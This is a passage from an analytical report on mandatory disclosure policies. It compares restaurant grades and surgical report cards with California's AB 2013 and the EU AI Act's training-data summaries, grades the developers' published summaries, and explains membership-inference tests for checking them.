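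In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend the original comparison with the rest of California. They accept that the fall in illness was not significant when they compared Los Angeles only with its southern neighbours, but suggest that grading in Los Angeles may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Even if so, that cannot explain a decline that began several years before the grades. The evidence that grades reduced illness is therefore weak, although they may have had a smaller effect.

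Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the rise in hygiene scores or the change in diners' behaviour. Grading may well have made restaurants cleaner without measurably reducing illness. But Loewenstein and colleagues note that some inspectors distorted their scores, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from generous scoring.

An earlier study, Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), drew on more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, according to the Privacy Research Group's *Comment on "Fudging the Nudge"* (2013). Ho found the inflated grades in San Diego and unreliable scores in New York that Bubb discussed, and also found that New York's grading system had diverted inspectors from more serious health hazards to disputes over grades. Shen and colleagues raise the same concern about AI, where checking paperwork could take staff away from investigating worse conduct.

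New York's restaurant grades may also be an example of the telltale heart effect. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015), a draft study from New York University, found that restaurants complied better with food safety rules after grading began, but that their sales did not rise significantly. Owners seem to have changed their behaviour even though it brought them little extra business.

Nearly 30 places around the world introduced restaurant grades after the 2003 study. Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators cited the study's reported fall in illness in 61% of the debates they identified. Disclosure can thus reassure policymakers as well as consumers. In this case, the reassurance came from evidence that nobody re-examined for almost 15 years.

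### Improving the record without reducing the harm

Some disclosure laws have led people to improve their reported results in ways that leave others worse off. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery. The figures were partly adjusted for how ill patients were, but surgeons and hospitals could still improve their records by turning away the most difficult cases.

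In 2003, David Dranove and three colleagues used national records of elderly patients to compare the two states that had report cards with others. Patients became better matched to hospitals, which was some of the intended effect, but surgeons and hospitals also selected healthier patients. On balance, spending rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for sicker people. The study covers only the first few years of report cards in two states, and hospitals may have adjusted later.

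The published death rate measured harm to patients who had surgery, but not to those who never got it. The EU summary leaves comparable gaps. A provider can keep domains off its list by taking the pages from Common Crawl, and it could avoid naming a large public dataset by using several smaller collections. Nobody has shown that developers do this, but they could do it without removing any copyrighted books or private messages from their data.

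Since 2023, American food companies have had to label sesame as an allergen. Keeping traces of it out of a shared bakery is difficult and expensive, and over-reporting sesame was less risky than under-reporting it, so some companies added it to products that had not contained it and declared it on the label. The labels were accurate, but people with a sesame allergy had fewer foods to choose from.

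There is less evidence here than for surgery. Shen and colleagues rely on a news report, and there is no estimate of how many products changed or how many people reacted to undeclared sesame before the rule. Still, this is a clear case of a company responding rationally to a label by making its product worse for the people the label was meant to help.

### What separates the successes from the failures

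Five features could explain why these policies had such different results: whether the disclosed measure tracks harm, whether it comes in a standard form, whether anyone checks it, whether its readers can take their business or support elsewhere, and whether a poor or missing disclosure carries a penalty. The penalty can be a fine, the loss of an investor, or a journal's refusal to publish.

| Policy | Tracks harm | Standard form | Checked | Audience with alternatives | Penalty | Result |
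|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fewer citations and injuries |
| Water reports | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Fewer recorded violations |
| Registering trials | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fewer favourable results, cause uncertain |
| Posting trial results | Partly | Yes | Partly | Few | Unused | Many late or missing |
| Restaurant grades | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Higher scores, effect on illness doubtful |
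| Surgeons' report cards | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Healthier patients selected |
| Sesame labels | Partly | Yes | Partly | Few | Mainly for omission | More products with sesame |

These ratings involve judgement, and seven policies are too few to establish which feature matters most. The comparison also cannot show whether a standard form helps, because all seven policies had one.

These cases suggest that a good measure matters more than whether the people it informs can go elsewhere. Surgeons' report cards had a standard form and independent data, and patients could choose another surgeon, but surgeons could improve their figures by avoiding sicker patients. Water customers had almost no choice of supplier, yet recorded violations fell. Having alternatives can still help. Baker and colleagues cite research showing that American electricity companies shifted away from fossil fuels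 after they had to disclose their fuel mix, and that companies serving mainly households shifted more.

In the mine and water studies, disclosure put extra pressure on companies to obey existing standards, which regulators could also enforce in other ways. A safety citation or a water violation exists only because a regulator has already decided what counts as unsafe, so the studies do not show that disclosure can replace substantive rules. Even with standards and other means of enforcement in place, disclosure reduced mine citations by only about a tenth and water violations by only about a third.

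### How the two AI laws compare

On the same five features, the EU summary does considerably better than AB 2013, but neither resembles the mine safety rule.

| Feature | AB 2013 | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks harm | Barely | Partly, mostly for copyright |
| Standard form | No | Yes |
| Checked | No routine check | Partly |
| Audience with alternatives | Few | Partly |
| Penalty | Weak and uncertain | Large, but new |

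Neither the California summary nor the European one contains a measure as close to actual harm as an injury count. Several of California's questions have the same answer for almost every large model, whatever its developer has done to reduce harm. The European template does better on copyright, because a provider that stops copying from a major publisher should eventually have a different domain list. It also covers how the provider treated opt-outs. The link between disclosed data and bias is looser, because developers can compensate for unbalanced data during training, as Shen and colleagues point out.

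The European template lets a reader compare two developers under the same headings. AB 2013 has no set format. California took the same approach with earlier privacy disclosures, and Shen and colleagues report that critics called those disclosures "functionally useless".

AB 2013 assigns no agency to check summaries. The AI Office can ask European providers for information, but it cannot confirm most of a summary by using the model. In mining, by contrast, inspectors visit the site and write the citations themselves.

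Californians who dislike one chatbot's training data may find that its rivals use similar data, though a hospital buying a specialised model may have more choice. In Europe, copyright holders can act on a summary without switching chatbots, if they have rights to enforce. Investors could put pressure on developers under either law, as they did on mine owners, but they would first have to find the summaries.

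California's fines for failing to disclose training data could be trivial for a large developer, unless a court counts many separate violations. The EU's fines are large enough to change a company's decisions, but the AI Office has been able to impose them only since August 2026, so there has been little time to learn how developers respond. Even large fines may not secure compliance if regulators never impose them, as with the rules on reporting clinical trial results.

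## What AI developers have published so far

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all published statements under both laws. Most of these statements are too general for copyright owners to learn whether a developer used their work. In the EU, developers published far more summaries around the time the AI Office gained the power to impose fines, but those from the largest developers still omit details that the template calls for.

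### The California statements

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's products in five short paragraphs. Anthropic answers the law's questions one by one, at greater length. The law firm Goodwin compared the two disclosures in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and found that neither company identifies a specific dataset. Tyler Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* examines Anthropic's answers in detail. The table draws on OpenAI's summary, Goodwin's comparison and Johnston's article, and covers eleven of the law's twelve topics.

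| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, trainers and researchers | Public web pages, third parties, users and human evaluators |
| Amount | "Trillions" of tokens | "Billions" of tokens |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio, audiovisual | Text, images, human preferences, safety data |
| Copyright | Some data may be protected | Some data may be protected |
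| Bought or licensed | Some comes through partners | Some comes through commercial arrangements |
| Personal information | Some data may include it | Present "incidentally" in web data |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it | Included if the source material contains it |
| Cleaning | Various techniques to improve performance and accuracy | Tools to obscure sensitive data |
| When collected | From about 2018, continuing | Varies, with a reference to each model's documentation |
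| When first used | 2021 | No date |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI had described GPT-5's training data in almost the same words as its answer on sources in August 2025, before AB 2013 took effect. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces that earlier description in full. The law therefore produced hardly any new information from OpenAI about sources, the question that matters most to copyright owners.

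Google covers its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, in one brief statement, according to Shen and colleagues. Google is slightly firmer than the others about personal data, stating that some datasets do include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information", although "and/or" leaves open which. It says that datasets "may include" copyrighted material, which it uses under licence or as the law allows. Johnston considers xAI's statement about as vague as OpenAI's, which is consistent with xAI's claim in court that it had revealed no trade secrets.

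Johnston's most serious complaint is that some of Anthropic's answers are incomplete or misleading. Anthropic's answer of "billions" gives readers very little information about the size of a newer model's training data, since Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens. Anthropic refers readers to its model documentation for collection dates, but Johnston found none in the document for Claude Opus 4.7. The statement also does not specifically mention Anthropic's project to buy and scan books, or the pirated books that litigation exposed.

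Johnston also argues, based mainly on an AI detector's result, that Anthropic had an AI model write the whole statement. AI authorship would matter less if the answers were complete. Still, both Johnston and Shen et al. rate Anthropic's statement as the most detailed of the California statements they examined.

Anthropic's entry on copyright shows what vagueness costs the reader. The company writes that its data "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights". An imaginary developer could write this instead:

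> Yes. Our text data includes about three million books. We bought and scanned two million, licensed 400,000 from publishers, and downloaded the rest from an online library that did not have permission to copy them. We stopped using that library in March 2025.

The second version is still a high-level summary because it does not name titles or explain how the developer chose or cleaned the books. But a publisher would immediately see a reason to investigate. A rival would learn roughly how many books the developer used, which has some commercial value.

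### What OpenAI told Europe

OpenAI disclosed more when it had to fill in the EU's template. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The summary names Common Crawl, OpenAI's own crawler (GPTBot) and three GPT models that OpenAI used to generate synthetic data. It also reports training on data from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

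OpenAI's two statements suggest that a standard form helps, which the seven policies compared earlier could not show. The EU's larger fines may explain part of the difference between the two statements, but some of the extra facts answer questions that California did not ask.

OpenAI did not provide all the information the template calls for. Instead of naming the most relevant domains, it listed kinds of website, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". When asked whether it had commercial licences from rightsholders, it ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no", and explained that it enters into "broad partnerships".

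OpenAI's dates are also hard to reconcile. In its California disclosure, it said that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary gives a crawling period that starts in about March 2013. The earlier date may refer to old pages in archives that other people compiled. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either document.

### How researchers grade the EU summaries

The most systematic attempt to judge these documents comes from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They wanted to separate how much a developer discloses from whether anyone can use it, so they give each summary two grades:

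- **Transparency** covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct.
- **Usefulness** covers whether readers can find, navigate and understand it well enough to act.

To calculate the grades, the researchers split the template into small pieces of information and wrote 242 tests, which check, for example, the provider's name and contact details separately. An evaluator scores each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is insufficient, then multiplies the score by a weight for the test's importance. The researchers average the results for each quality within each section of the document, combine these averages into overall percentages, and convert the percentages to letter grades from A+ to F.

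They skip tests that do not apply, so a developer that used no synthetic data isn't penalized for leaving out details about it. But they treat optional fields as mandatory, to reward developers who go beyond the minimum, so a low grade does not prove that a summary breaks the law.

One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result, so the lack of recorded disagreement is weak evidence that independent graders would agree. The overall percentages also don't match a plain average of the section scores. Apertus, a Swiss model family, averages 95.2% for transparency across the eight sections but has a reported total of 92.9%. Using plain averages wouldn't change the transparency ranking of the five documents, but it would change the usefulness ranking. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 leads SpeakLeash's Bielik by 86% to 71% in the reported usefulness totals, but Bielik leads by about 83%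 to 70% in plain averages.

In January 2026, the researchers could find only five documents to grade. Four were summaries from smaller developers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI. The fifth was a Microsoft file about its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but did not claim to be the required summary. The Microsoft file got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Under a heading about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which fills in the field without answering the question.

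The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the researchers work, now keeps a running table of results. The grades below come from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
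| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |

Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative have far less money than the other four. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue that if small teams can complete the template without too much trouble, wealthy companies can too.

That argument about effort is persuasive, but the small developers also have simpler data to describe. Maynard found in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the summaries for Apertus and two other open models listed no commercial licences, no crawling by the developers and no user data. Apertus scored 100% for transparency on crawled data, but it had little to explain in that section. Open developers also have less to lose from disclosure, since many already tell the public which datasets they use.

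Large companies can do somewhat better than the four in the table. The chipmaker NVIDIA got a B and a C+ for its Nemotron 3 models, and Adobe got a C+ and a B+ for its Firefly image generator.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers without using the EU's form. Its first version had ten indicators about data, including its size and composition, how developers processed it, and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. The 2025 index found that companies were especially secretive about training data, but this was before the large developers published their EU summaries. Shen and colleagues add that the index can be used to compare developers but does not make clear what harm a better score on each indicator would reduce.

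### From five summaries to eighty

The leading developers were slow to publish. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU's disclosure duty began. Google followed with Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral released its third generation of models around the start of December. Open Future found only short descriptions of these models' training data, far below what the template required. All three companies had signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working to understand the requirements.

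AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported very different results five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The lab's count had doubled again by early December.

| Date | Summaries found | Models missing one | Share of these models with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5, counting Microsoft's file | Not counted | |
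| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

Fines probably contributed to the increase. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked as version 1 and dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July. But these are the dates of the last update, and Maynard had already listed the GPT-5.5 summary before enforcement began, so OpenAI may have published it before 29 July.

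There are at least three other explanations for the rise:

- **New releases.** Developers kept launching models, and each new one needed a summary. OpenAI dated the GPT-6 Astra summary 2 September, the day before the model went on sale in the EU.
- **Transition dates.** Maynard argues that the later deadline for older models accounts for many of the early gaps, and that a list of who had published mostly showed who had recently launched something.
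- **Better searching.** No official register exists, and the researchers had to learn where each company kept its documents. Some of the summaries they found in August may have been online for months.

None of these fully explains Gemini 3. Google launched it after the duty took effect. The researchers found no summary from Google in January, but Maynard listed one before enforcement began. Unless the researchers missed it, Google published the summary months late, shortly before it could be fined.

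Developers published many more summaries between August and December, but the share of identified models with one did not rise (last column of the table). The lab's December list of missing summaries includes 14 Google models, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. Some of these may not need their own summary, because a provider can cover several versions of a model in one document.

The share could also be too high. The 80 summaries include several for older Microsoft models, whose summaries are not due until 2027. The list of missing summaries includes none from Alibaba or Moonshot, although the lab had pointed out in August the lack of summaries from Chinese developers.

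### The same faults in most summaries

After the August deadline, AI Accountability Lab found the same problems in many summaries:

- **They are hard to find.** Google, Anthropic and Mistral put theirs on dedicated pages that the researchers found almost by accident. OpenAI's were in a general help page about the AI Act. Maynard had to extract Hugging Face's from the code of a web application.
- **They do not name websites.** As of August, no provider had said which sites it crawled, although the template asks. Reddit has sued Anthropic for allegedly copying its users' comments, but the lab found no list of crawled domains in Anthropic's summary.
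- **They do not date web archives.** Common Crawl publishes new collections of pages regularly. A developer that names it without giving the version leaves website owners unable to check whether their pages were in the collection it used.
- **They use "may" in place of "did".** Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content. OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra likewise lists measures that "may include" automated filters. A reader cannot tell whether either company applied them to the model in question.
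- **They do not make clear which models they cover.** Google used one document for whole families of models, even where it had trained them differently. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries, which often showed important differences.

Some companies also failed to name their crawlers. Website owners need those names to block the crawlers or opt their pages out of training.

xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) has another kind of hedge. The company says that its public text includes, "for example, certain" scientific writing, legal documents, social media posts and source code. "For example" means that the list is incomplete, and "certain" means that even the listed items are only partly included. The lab also found no mention of child sexual abuse material in the section of xAI's Grok summary on removing illegal content.

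The lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick" their way out of the obligation. Its researchers support strong disclosure rules, and Gahntz works for Mozilla, whose foundation had pressed for a more detailed template. But the most important fault doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, since the template asks for domain names and OpenAI's most recent summary in this record contains none.

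The two-grade method suits these faults well because a developer can fill in nearly every box and get a C+ for transparency, while a novelist or a small publisher may still have no information they can act on.

### The AI Office's first requests

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said the companies included developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. In separate requests, the office asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and safety.

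A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, then a fine for failing to answer. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order a company to take specific steps, or impose the larger fines for breaking the Act. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, describes the AI Office as very cooperative before August and expects it to be more demanding now. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn of gaps in summaries that outsiders could not see.

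The requests may already have had some effect. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had graded summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent as well. The timing fits, but new releases and better searching could again explain part of the change.

There is less evidence of an effect on quality. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated nine days after the requests went out, still named no websites. OpenAI had not told Euractiv whether it had received a request. In early December, AI Accountability Lab described the AI Office's investigation of the summaries as still under way.

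The AI Office also has other urgent work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A vague domain list may seem a low priority by comparison.

### Why a developer may prefer to stay vague

The fear of lawsuits that helped to make developers secretive also gives them a reason to publish vague summaries. Anthropic, for example, agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over claims about its training data. Suppose that a developer cares only about money. It will stay vague if:

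*q* × *F* < *d* × *L*

Here *F* is the fine for a vague summary and *q* is the chance of having to pay it. *L* is the cost of losing a copyright case, and *d* is how much a candid summary raises the chance of losing one.

Under AB 2013, ten poor statements could bring a fine of as little as $25,000 if a court counts one violation for each. Even if that fine were certain, a developer facing a possible $1.5 billion loss would be better off financially staying vague whenever candid statements would raise its chance of losing by more than about 1 in 60,000. The result would be completely different if a court counted a violation for every user, but no developer knows whether a court would do so.

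The calculation is different under the EU's rules. A company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. Suppose it also faced a possible copyright loss of €1.5 billion. If it thought it had a 1% chance of receiving the maximum fine for a vague disclosure, vagueness would cost it less than candour if candour raised the chance of the copyright loss by more than 0.4 percentage points. If it thought the chance of the fine was 50%, candour would have to raise the chance of the copyright loss by more than 20 percentage points. The size of the EU's fines therefore matters much less than whether companies expect the AI Office to impose them for vague disclosures as well as for missing ones.

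The calculation leaves out damage to a company's reputation, and *L* could fall to zero if courts decide that training on copyrighted work is lawful. The calculation also cannot explain every omission. Litigation had already exposed Anthropic's use of pirated books, so claimants would have learned little if its California statement had mentioned them. The company may have thought that a high-level summary did not have to mention them.

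OpenAI's lobbying suggests that it cares about disclosures specific enough to support a legal claim. In December 2025, its copyright counsel asked California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training dataset, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). The counsel pointed instead to the company's growing cooperation with rightsholders, such as its contract with the Associated Press.

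Open Future suggests two further motives. Developers may have been waiting for a rival to publish the first full summary, since none wants to reveal more than its competitors. They may also be reluctant to admit that they all train on much the same data, namely whatever public data they can get.

### The developers' defence

Developers have a good legal argument in California, because the statute leaves "high-level summary" undefined. Goodwin thinks OpenAI and Anthropic applied the phrase to each of the twelve topics separately, which is a reasonable reading. The firm also points out that a developer that copies much of the public web often cannot verify who owns each item or what terms apply to it. Such a developer is sometimes being honest when it says its data "may" include copyrighted material.

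It is a poor answer to other questions, because a developer knows when it first used a dataset and whether it ran a filter. It can also search a large dataset for personal information and report what it found, even if it cannot find every example. Johnston makes this point about Anthropic's entry on aggregate consumer information, which says only that the data may include such information if the sources do, something that would be true of any dataset.

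Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold information, at least about unusual sources. xAI expects rivals, including OpenAI, to copy its data choices, and told the court that it would copy OpenAI's too, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. Open Future takes nearly the opposite view and expects complete EU summaries to list nearly identical domains and reveal no meaningful secrets.

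Both could be right about different parts of the data. The EU's list ranks domains by how much content the developer copied from each, so it would mostly show very large websites that every developer already knows about. A small, specialised source that gives one company an advantage would more likely fall outside the top 10%. Trade secrecy is therefore a weak reason to leave out the whole list.

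## Whether anyone can check that a disclosure is true

Most summaries published so far are too vague to prove false. More specific summaries would be more useful, but readers would have to trust the details or find a way to check them.

### Unchecked labels on food and apps

Food labels show that a mandatory disclosure can follow a standard form and still be wrong. Labels on nearly half of sampled American foods misstated their vitamin content, a finding that reached the AI debate through a 2015 article by the law professor Lisa Heinzerling. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (2015), Heinzerling partly blames faulty regulation for how unhealthily Americans eat despite their interest in food. The sample is old and covered only two vitamins, but regulators gave up random sampling even though any competent laboratory can measure vitamins.

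Shen and colleagues explain that American consumers have no federal right to sue over a misleading food label, but competitors do. The juice company POM Wonderful used that right to sue Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice. A juice maker can buy a rival's drink and have it analysed, but no laboratory test will list a chatbot's training data for a rival developer that buys access to it.

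Apple's privacy labels are a closer parallel, because app developers write them about their own use of data. *Lalaine* (2022) examined the code of 5,102 iPhone apps, compared each app's data flows with its label, and traced why some labels were wrong. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) covered about 100 times as many apps by comparing their labels with their privacy policies. This takes much less work than examining code, but it can show only that two of a company's statements disagree, not which one is true. The same kind of comparison revealed the conflicting start dates in OpenAI's two summaries.

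*Honesty is the Best Policy* also cites research showing that demand for an app falls when its label reveals that it collects sensitive data. An honest developer can therefore lose customers to a dishonest one unless somebody checks the labels. People can check an app by running it and watching what data it sends. But an AI model's training is over by the time the model goes on sale, and the finished model contains no readable list of what it learned from.

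### False entries and missing entries

A summary can be false because it lists data the developer never used or omits data the developer did use. A checker can test a listed dataset by getting a copy and looking for traces of it in the model, but has to guess what is missing to find an omission.

Copyright owners can start with their own work and guess whether a developer trained on it, but nobody is well placed to check that a whole list of sources is complete. Developers who fear lawsuits also have more reason to omit sources than to invent them.

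### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a family of statistical tests for whether a model was trained on a particular document. Most versions rely on the fact that a model usually predicts text slightly better if it has seen that text before. A typical test has five steps:

1. **Score the document.** The tester feeds it to the model and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is the document's score.
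2. **Allow for easy text.** Almost any model can predict a nursery rhyme. The tester therefore subtracts the score from a reference model, a similar one that did not train on the document. As *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains, text that both models predict well is simply easy, while text that only the first predicts well may be memorised.
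3. **Score similar documents that the model has not seen.** These show what scores look like without training.
4. **Choose a threshold.** The tester might pick the score that only 1% of the unseen documents exceed.
5. **Flag every candidate above the threshold.**

The true positive rate is the share of documents in the training data that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of documents outside the training data that it flags.

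Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, of which only 20 were in the training data. A test with a true positive rate of 50% finds 10 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 of the other 9,980, so fewer than one in ten of its accusations is right. If the false positive rate were 0.01%, it would flag about one innocent article, and 10 accusations out of 11 would be right. In general, if *p* is the share of candidates that were in the data, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate:

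share of flagged documents that were in the data = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

When *p* is small, even a low *F* produces more false accusations than true ones.

### Results for single documents

Many early tests looked better than they were because the documents used in training differed from the unused ones in other ways, such as their date. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* with a controlled experiment on OLMo 2, an open model whose developer publishes its training data. They took 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one from each pair, and repeated a late stage of the model's training with the chosen documents swapped in. The developer's original model served as the reference because it had been trained on the same data apart from the swaps. Someone checking a secretive company's model would not have such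 a good reference.

For new documents that appeared once, training raised the probability the model gave to each token by about 2% on average. In 85% of pairs, the document added to the training data gained more than its partner. But the gains varied so much between documents that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the main test identified only 3.8% of the documents in the training data. The table applies these rates to 100,000 candidate documents.

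| Share of candidates in the training data | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flagged documents that were in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50% | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

A stricter threshold made accusations based on this test even less reliable, because at a false positive rate of 0.1% it detected only 0.19% of the documents in the training data. The bottom row may be realistic for a large news site, given how much of the web developers copy, but about a fifth of the accusations would still be false.

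Some documents are much easier to detect. The test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange when its threshold was set for that type of text. For scientific papers, detection rose from 6% after one exposure to 79% after eight. An author whose work appears in many places on the web therefore has a better chance of proving its use than an author whose work appears once.

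Stronger tests have had limited success too. For *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), researchers trained thousands of reference models for LiRA, one of the most powerful methods. In realistic settings, a document from the training data scored higher than one from outside it less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Many verdicts on individual documents changed with the random order of the training data, making them no more stable than a coin toss. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise found that LiRA's near-perfect precision fell substantially when the models were well trained and a realistic share of the tested items came from the training data.

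Checking disclosures looks more feasible for the later stages of training, which use much less data. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a review, reports that rigorous tests do no better than guessing on pre-training data but work markedly better on fine-tuning data, which is used to adapt a model. The tests are also improving. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes one that is nearly twice as accurate as earlier ones.

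It is hard to know how these results apply to the leading commercial models, which are far larger than those in the two main experiments. In the 2025 study, larger models were easier to test when the amount of training data stayed the same. But *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) cites a theoretical result that accuracy falls towards the level of random guessing as the training set grows, and developers have increased both model size and the amount of training data.

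### Copies, near-copies and text matching

Even a high-confidence result may identify the wrong document, because the web contains many near-copies. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested 200 news articles that had also appeared elsewhere in slightly different versions. They set their test to give 1% false positives. When a model had trained on another version but not the article itself, the test wrongly flagged the article as training data 99.7% of the time. Removing the closest copies from the data and retraining did not solve the problem.

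These researchers fine-tuned their models on the articles, which probably left a stronger trace than pre-training would. Still, a newspaper that runs agency stories could easily face the same difficulty. It might show that a developer used a story, but not that the developer copied it from the newspaper's website. Evidence of use could be enough for the agency's copyright claim, but it would not show that the newspaper's domain was missing from an EU summary.

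A simpler test is to give a model the start of a passage and see whether it produces the rest word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) evaluated this test in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model, removed from its training data every exact copy of the passages it could complete, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to about 40% of those passages. When they also removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%.

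Most of the surviving passages had near-copies in the training data or followed a predictable pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. A long, distinctive completion is therefore good evidence that the training data contained something very similar, but not that it contained that exact text.

A model's failure to complete a passage is much weaker evidence that the passage was absent from the training data. Of the 1,000 documents that the test in *Exploring the limits* ranked highest, 713 were training documents. A 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce even the easiest of these would require more than 230,000 attempts.

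Text matching can also mislead inspectors who have access to the training data. Shen and colleagues warn that a search for exact wording misses paraphrases, translations and copies with typing errors. A developer could even alter a text so that a search would not find it.

### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence about single documents can add up to strong evidence about a collection. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes dataset inference, in which a tester scores many suspect documents, and many that the model wasn't trained on, for signs of training. The tester then checks whether the suspect group shows stronger signs on average. Averaging tends to cancel out random differences between documents.

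Banaei and colleagues' figures show how quickly this happens. The average difference within a pair was 0.0221 on their scale, and its standard deviation, a measure of how much pairs varied, was 0.0309. For *n* pairs, the signal relative to the noise is:

0.0221 / (0.0309 / √*n*)

This is about 0.7 for one pair and 2.6 for 13 pairs. With 13 pairs, a test that wrongly flags a developer 5% of the time would detect real use about 80% of the time. A publisher with thousands of articles has far more than 13 pairs.

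A fair comparison is hard to find. When the test compared 13 scientific papers that the model had never seen with StackExchange posts, it wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Training on other papers had made all such papers more familiar to the model. Testing more documents would not fix this, because the error affects every paper in the collection.

Few owners have suitable unseen documents. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found measurable differences even between two random sets of posts by one blogger, and proposed using AI-generated text for the comparison instead. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to control the rate of false accusations and identify suspicious documents within a collection, but its guarantees also depend on having comparable documents.

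Testers also need a good reference model. Banaei and colleagues would have needed 87 pairs instead of 13 if their only reference had been an earlier published version of OLMo 2. A secretive developer may not publish earlier versions, and may hide the probabilities that most tests use. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) does not need these probabilities. It trains the model further on the suspect data and measures how its answers change, which works only if the tester can train the model.

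### Planting markers in advance

Owners can make testing easier by planting a marker, a piece of text that is very unlikely to appear anywhere else. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random and hides it in its web pages. Later, the publisher checks how well a model predicts each of the 1,000 strings. If the model predicts the planted string best, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 1,000. The 999 unused strings provide a fair comparison, which ordinary documents lack, and a random string has no near-copies elsewhere on the web.

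Shen and colleagues consider markers much firmer evidence than ordinary membership tests, but list two unsolved problems: making markers survive a developer's attempts to remove them, and making their traces easy to detect. These aims may conflict. A marker that appears once would probably leave a faint trace, but repeating it on every page would make it easier for the developer's cleaning software to find.

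Markers also don't help with text that developers have already copied. A marker can reach a model through a public archive such as Common Crawl, so finding one does not show that the developer visited the publisher's site.

### Proving what went into training

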